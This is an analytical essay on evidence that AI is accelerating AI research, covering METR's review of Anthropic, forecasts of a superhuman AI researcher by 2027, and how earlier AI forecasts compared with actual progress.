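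METR's estimate depends heavily on the choice of data and method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with the release of Mythos and no other change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Epoch AI's index of public models shows steady growth since September 2024, so the evidence for a recent doubling comes mainly from inside one company.

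METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted it. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz believes the redacted case is stronger than the public one, and he may be right, but outsiders have to rely on METR's word much more for the cause of the speed-up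 than for its size.

#### Anthropic's own figures

By Anthropic's count, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) that the share had since passed 90%. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, with people supervising only at a high level. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

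Neither figure translates directly into research speed. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer contributes per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A METR research note (2026) showed that two quite different situations could produce this increase. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but output rose only eightfold because extra code is of little use until other work catches up. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, and engineers wrote more because additional code was valuable.

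Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic was less sure in the private version of that report, where it called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low,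 but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met it. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds less to METR's measurement than it might seem to.

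### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and reported finding no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code too, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and investment.

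This differs from Anthropic, where the index rose faster and METR ruled out computation as the reason. AI writes a high share of the code at both companies, so one can infer little from that share. Anthropic may have better models for research or may use them more effectively. METR's lower estimate for all developers together fits that explanation, but it would also fit if Anthropic's own index overstates the change.

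A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Some people use the term for any contribution by AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without people (METR, 2026). In the first sense, Kavukcuoglu's remark can be true even though the process is far from sustaining itself. The remark is still hard to reconcile with the October report of no significant speed-up, unless the effect grew quickly in the autumn. The October report deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because a measured index is stronger evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

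### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted the earliest dates in the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

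The forecast starts from METR's two central guesses, a doubled pace of progress and an 80% share of that speed-up for AI. From these, the group estimates that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2 raised to the power of 0.8. The same calculation would give 1.23 if the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and 2.4 at the high end.

#### Why a doubling implies much more help for researchers

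Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2 requires speeding up researchers' work by much more. Cotra shows why with a rough calculation in which training computation grows fivefold a year and software efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grows fiftyfold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 50², or 2,500-fold, a year. If computation still grew only fivefold, software efficiency would have to grow 500-fold, which is about 2.7 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts this factor at two to three.

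Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, then a 2.7-fold overall speed-up requires labour to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Finding improvements faster also means reaching the harder ones sooner, so Cotra raises her final guess to about tenfold. She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a far greater change than hiring ten times as many people.

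Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of staff in May for its small sample, framing and coarse answers, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Cotra's arithmetic also shows how hard it is to keep accelerating. To double the pace again through software alone, software would have to improve at about six times its original rate, and labour would have to go about 37 times as fast as without AI. That requires a further fivefold increase in labour speed after the first sevenfold increase, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. More capable AI may well provide that increase, but a second doubling doesn't follow automatically from the first.

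#### How the group gets to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
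| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary spurt, several of the dates would move later together. The simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which may make their dates too late.

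The February date comes from the group's simulation model, which generates many possible futures with different assumptions. The group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the futures had reached that level. In most of those, AI was improving extremely fast, so it unsurprisingly reached superhuman research a few months later. A model that gives such a low probability to what apparently happened may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that match aren't necessarily a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model failed and examine possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

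So the forecast depends on METR's central estimate being about right, AI being the main cause, Anthropic's index tracking the skills that research requires, and no bottleneck appearing in the next year. The public can partly check the first, but the most important evidence about the causes and bottlenecks is in the redacted parts of METR's report.

### Doubts about self-sustaining growth

Few critics deny that AI helps with AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some participants in a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University saw this help as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Compilers and search engines also made programmers faster without causing runaway acceleration. That comparison became harder to defend once AI began to lead a quarter of the research at one company, but even a tool that greatly speeds up its own development for a time need not cause such acceleration.

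Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt could end. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Total computation falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient, and further work on the improved process gains almost nothing. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can more than double its speed on that chip. AI currently does best at optimising things that a program can measure, and these improvements may run out soonest.

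AI could also keep getting better at designing algorithms without improving as quickly at everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. It would show up mainly in work whose results a model can check quickly. METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with a narrow acceleration because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

Epoch AI's essay is sceptical because software progress may depend on growth in training computation. If much of the past gain in efficiency came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, the historical estimates of r count gains from chips as gains from research. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would then achieve less than those estimates predict. The essay expects automation to speed up progress but probably not to cause an explosion, and it puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency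 in a single year at about 15%. It acknowledges that better data might get round the limit, since much of the recent progress came without much growth in training computation.

The METR researchers who worked on the economic model don't think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A better answer is hard to reach partly because the companies don't publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. With several years of those figures, economists could estimate whether AI's contribution to the research is growing faster than the research is getting harder.

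## How well forecasters predicted the pace

Many older forecasts about AI can now be checked, though it is too early to score the forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Most forecasters expected benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue to grow more slowly than they did. The best-known forecasts that overestimated the pace were mostly about how soon AI would replace people at work.

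### Mathematics benchmarks and the Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, the collection of school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had $5,000 in prizes.

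The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters predicted it would reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. They had thought scores this high extremely unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition programs can cope with pictures altered to fool them.

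The record MATH score came from Minerva, which Google published on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. But a longer-range forecast was also too pessimistic. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50%.

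In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his forecasts for the following June, and they were fairly accurate. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and that accuracy on MMLU was slightly above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

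In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at at least 16% and Christiano at less than 8%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out how much credibility each would gain if he were right. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, or log₂(16/8), because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, or log₂(92/84), because both had thought that outcome likely.

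Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as a hit for Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had given odds of about five to one against it, so the result is better evidence that both forecasters were too cautious.

The medal was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had expected a gold medal to depend heavily on which problems came up, so he gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither system solved it. He had planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40% after a gold medal, but by somewhat less if AI still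 couldn't solve the hardest problems.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a far larger exercise, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For four months, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually in geopolitics. They went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

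By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened with AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
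| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The experts' lead on AI may not reflect better judgement in general, since the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have helped them with AI and hurt them with hydrogen.

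### Cotra's date for human-level AI

People can check a benchmark forecast on the date it specifies. Human-level AI has not arrived, so for now they can check only the assumptions behind forecasts of its arrival date. The most influential of these forecasts was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which put the most likely arrival around the 2050s.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computation in a human brain, and another was the computation in every animal brain during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴⁵ operations. She then projected the growth of effective compute to find the year when developers could afford the training.

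*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and the price of chips. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and the figure from Epoch AI's data was about 200%, or a threefold gain. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

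Small differences in annual growth matter a great deal when so much growth is needed. If human-level AI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's growth rates changed over time, so this calculation doesn't reproduce her dates, but the effect is similar. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added AI's help with research to her model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved to 2030. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

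Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the figure because researchers could test ideas directly on a benchmark but not yet on a human-level system. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already found the best savings. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

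In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had almost no alternative to the study she used, and that even rounding its figure up would have left the date far too late. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 revision had shortened the timeline by changing about five other things, so the model could have produced earlier dates. Neither could prove his case, but the error in the algorithm figure is enough to explain most of the gap.

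The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. It depends on Cotra's guesses about how much computation human-level AI needs, and no one has been able to test those guesses.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and judged them about right. They were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and they correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. Only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been almost sure it would by then.

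Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already been reached when she asked. For example, an AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five others that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

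The experts' predictions got worse as the date approached, which is odd. Alexander suspects that many respondents give a delay that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If a moderately hard task always seems about six years away, people will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first group will look far more accurate, although both reasoned in the same way. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between the shift expected from a fixed date (none) and from a fixed delay (six years).

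The researchers' answers also depended on the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same thing about every occupation, after questions about particular jobs, the median was 2138.

The good grade for the 2016 forecasts no longer holds for the harder milestones either, because in 2023 Alexander could judge only the milestones that had come due or been reached early. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066, and researchers in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI did it in 2026, 40 years earlier than the first group expected and 11 years earlier than the second.

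By 2023, researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. They still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Grace surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and Todd reports a median of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Clay institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

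Specialists who forecast regularly did better, but still expected progress to take longer than it did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. They thought this more likely than not, so the forecast wasn't clearly wrong. But it happened within the first year, which would have had a chance of about 4% if the 60% were spread evenly over the 15 years.

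### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A different group predicted benchmark results well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. They weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

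| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

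The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two benchmarks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, so people who answered late had an easier task. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned that companies wouldn't want to advertise how well their models could hack.

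The respondents were less accurate about effects outside the benchmarks. OpenAI rated the risk of its models in several areas, and the respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would rise. But they gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, but they had paid less attention to the other way a model could reach the high rating, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

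The respondents' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to triple in a year at most, which would have brought it to only $19 billion even from the true figure, and it grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

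Cotra came third out of the 421. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. The revenue error runs counter to the common criticism that AI enthusiasts overestimate how useful the technology will be.

The next forecasts were wrong in a more familiar way. FrontierMath contains about 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which eight teams of students and specialists had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than the average team but lower than all the teams' answers combined.

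Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August and was more bullish than most of its members. He predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming contest problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. Models scored 53% by the end of 2025. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He explains that he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

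In October 2026, Todd scored these and other people's forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured a three-hour horizon in April. Todd's own guess of six hours looked about right in October. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of the year may be too high. He and most of the others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

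#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide confidence interval. In early March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

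Her January forecast has proved more accurate than she expected. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new tasks, close to her median and well inside her range. The comparison is imperfect because the new tasks differ from the old ones and the companies have stronger unreleased models. Even so, on the published figures, her March revision was too high by much more than her January forecast was too low.

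### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country has a shortage of them. Hinton's remark made one claim about what AI could do and another about jobs, and the ledger's verdict concerns the claim about jobs. Software can match a radiologist at spotting a given abnormality on a scan without taking over the rest of the job or being allowed to work unsupervised.

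Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

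Musk also said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, along with a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The verdict on Altman's prediction is more debatable, since programmers were using agents heavily by the end of the year, and it depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

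Dario Amodei's forecast about programming is easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't, and the ledger lists the forecast as a miss. At his own company, the share had passed 90% by September 2026, about 18 months after he spoke. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expect in six months tends to take between six and 18. The leaders' dates were too early, but someone who extended them this way would have made more accurate forecasts than most experts.

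#### *AI 2027*

The most detailed of the aggressive forecasts is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In its story, a fictional company's AI automates programming and then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

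In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It had predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. A leading AI company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. AI's contribution to research speed was also behind the prediction, mainly because the group decided that it had overestimated the starting point. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

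The group's original chart of its time-horizon forecast contained an error. Horizons had grown only 0.66 times as fast as that chart showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the group's model actually predicted.

The overall grade rose later in the year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Todd points out that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, while Anthropic had about $65 billion. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI, which had been behind the scenario in February, was five months ahead of it. The November figure depends on METR's rough guess about causes, so this grade could change again.

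*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as unsettled, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Why forecasters went wrong

#### Treating percentages as a straight line

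Todd blames part of his error on how he read benchmark scores. He used to think of a rise from 2% to 4% as closer to one from 10% to 12%, but now regards it as equal to one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of a correct answer double every six months. Its score then rises to 4%, 7.5%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. Someone who sees only the first three scores and keeps adding the latest gain of about 3.6 points will predict 22% after another two years, but the score will be 57% if the odds keep doubling.

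The same distortion affects how people judge a forecast afterwards. AI Digest's respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points and underestimated the OSWorld score by nearly 13, which makes the second error look much worse. Measured in odds, the two errors are almost the same size, a factor of about 1.7 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.8 for OSWorld.

That doesn't explain the whole error, though. Hypermind's MATH forecast already implied that the odds of a correct answer would double in less than a year, but they actually rose almost fourteenfold. Forecasters might have done better with a closer precedent, such as one that a commenter on Steinhardt's first report mentioned. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, the top score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. New benchmarks often start with low scores partly because few people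 have tried them.

#### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

Progress sped up around 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd says his forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. Progress then followed the new trend, so his forecasts were too slow in nearly every area.

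Cotra did much the same in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months would have given nearly 50. Her forecast of 24 hours turned out fairly close, which shows that expecting some slowing isn't always a mistake. That approach went wrong in 2025 because so many forecasters expected slowing on so many questions at once.

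#### Relying on the usual rate of change

Good forecasters normally start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and most dramatic changes don't happen by any given date. This approach worked well across the 2022 tournament as a whole. Individual participants could not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

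The "no change" rule works very badly for AI, and it probably hurt superforecasters' predictions most because their training makes them wary of dramatic change. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50% in the summer of 2022, while the tournament was running. Steinhardt suggests that some forecasters didn't have time to take this result into account, and that the experts, who did better, may have heard about it sooner. Extending a measured trend, like assuming no change, uses base rates, and it would have produced better forecasts than their judgement did.

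#### Which forecasts people score

Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, while AI Forecast Ledger counted one of its first five settled forecasts as correct and found that the other four had overestimated AI. Both can be right because they collected different forecasts. The ledger tracks the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold and to come from people with something to sell. Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys, where people had little to gain from a striking answer. The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and, by its own grading, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

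Some forecasting errors also show up sooner than others. If a researcher predicts that AI will do something in 2054 and it happens in 2026, people can see her error immediately, but if it won't happen until 2090, they can't see it until 2054. So at any moment, the long-range forecasts that people can score are nearly all underestimates of the pace, even if the forecasters have no bias. Short-range promises that fail, by contrast, show up as overestimates within a year or two.

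This doesn't fully explain the 2022 survey's errors. AI reached eight of the survey's 32 milestones before the date by which researchers had given them even a 10% chance. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect at most about three to be reached that early. ChatGPT alone accounted for five, so those five are connected, but the researchers had clearly been too sure that nothing like it was close.

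#### Confusing what AI can do with what people do with it

Forecasters who famously overestimated how soon AI would replace radiologists and drivers assumed that a capable system would quickly displace people. Licensing, liability, public trust and the parts of each job that were hard to automate slowed this. Revenue is the main real-world effect that didn't lag, since it grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. But firms can spend heavily on AI while keeping their staff, so high revenue doesn't mean AI has replaced many workers.

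### Whether past errors justify a shorter timeline

A forecaster who has repeatedly predicted milestones too late has some reason to move her next forecast earlier, if she still forecasts the same way. Suppose several milestones each arrived in half the time she expected. If she uses the same method to predict that the next one is 20 years away, it is reasonable to halve that to ten. If she has since switched to extrapolating from a faster trend and now predicts ten years, she has already made the correction, and halving again to five would count the same error twice.

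The researchers who predicted in 2024 that AI would produce a major mathematical proof around 2054 clearly should move their other AI forecasts earlier too, particularly for work that a program can check. Todd, by contrast, says he corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. People who already follow the post-2024 trend need a new reason to expect even faster progress, such as METR's evidence from Anthropic, and other people's underestimates don't provide one.

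Some forecasters also overcorrected. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, partly because progress was slower than in its own scenario, and then shortened them sharply in 2026. Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours looks high given the figures published so far. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 predicted the benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. A forecaster can predict next year's scores correctly and still misjudge how much those scores have to do with human-level AI.

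The size of the correction should also depend on the milestone. Forecasts for hard mathematics were decades too late, but those for jobs and GDP have been about right or too early. A timeline for AI that can do nearly all human work depends on both kinds of progress, so correcting it by the mathematics error alone would probably give a date that is too early.

Forecasters can often improve a forecast more by widening its range than by moving its median. Cotra's 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many people in the field now think most likely, largely because it treated uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers. Steinhardt and the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median forecast for the MATH score in 2024, about 80%, but the top of his range was 97.5% and the top of theirs was 95%. By the following summer, the Metaculus crowd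 gave a 7% chance of a score above his limit and a 15% chance of one above theirs.

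## How evidence about pace bears on an estimate of risk

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have some reason to expect the next milestones sooner. They need a separate calculation to decide whether they should also think a catastrophe more likely, and by how much. Bayes' rule makes this calculation simple if they write probabilities as odds.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Written as odds, a 5% probability of catastrophe is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. For someone who has just observed fast progress, the rule is:

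odds after = odds before × P(fast progress if catastrophe) / P(fast progress if no catastrophe)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two people both start with a 5% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. One thinks fast progress was twice as probable in worlds that end in catastrophe as in worlds that don't, so she multiplies her odds by 2. Her new odds are 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. The other thinks fast progress was equally probable either way, so he multiplies by 1 and stays at 5%. They have seen the same progress, and their estimates now differ only because they disagree about the likelihood ratio.

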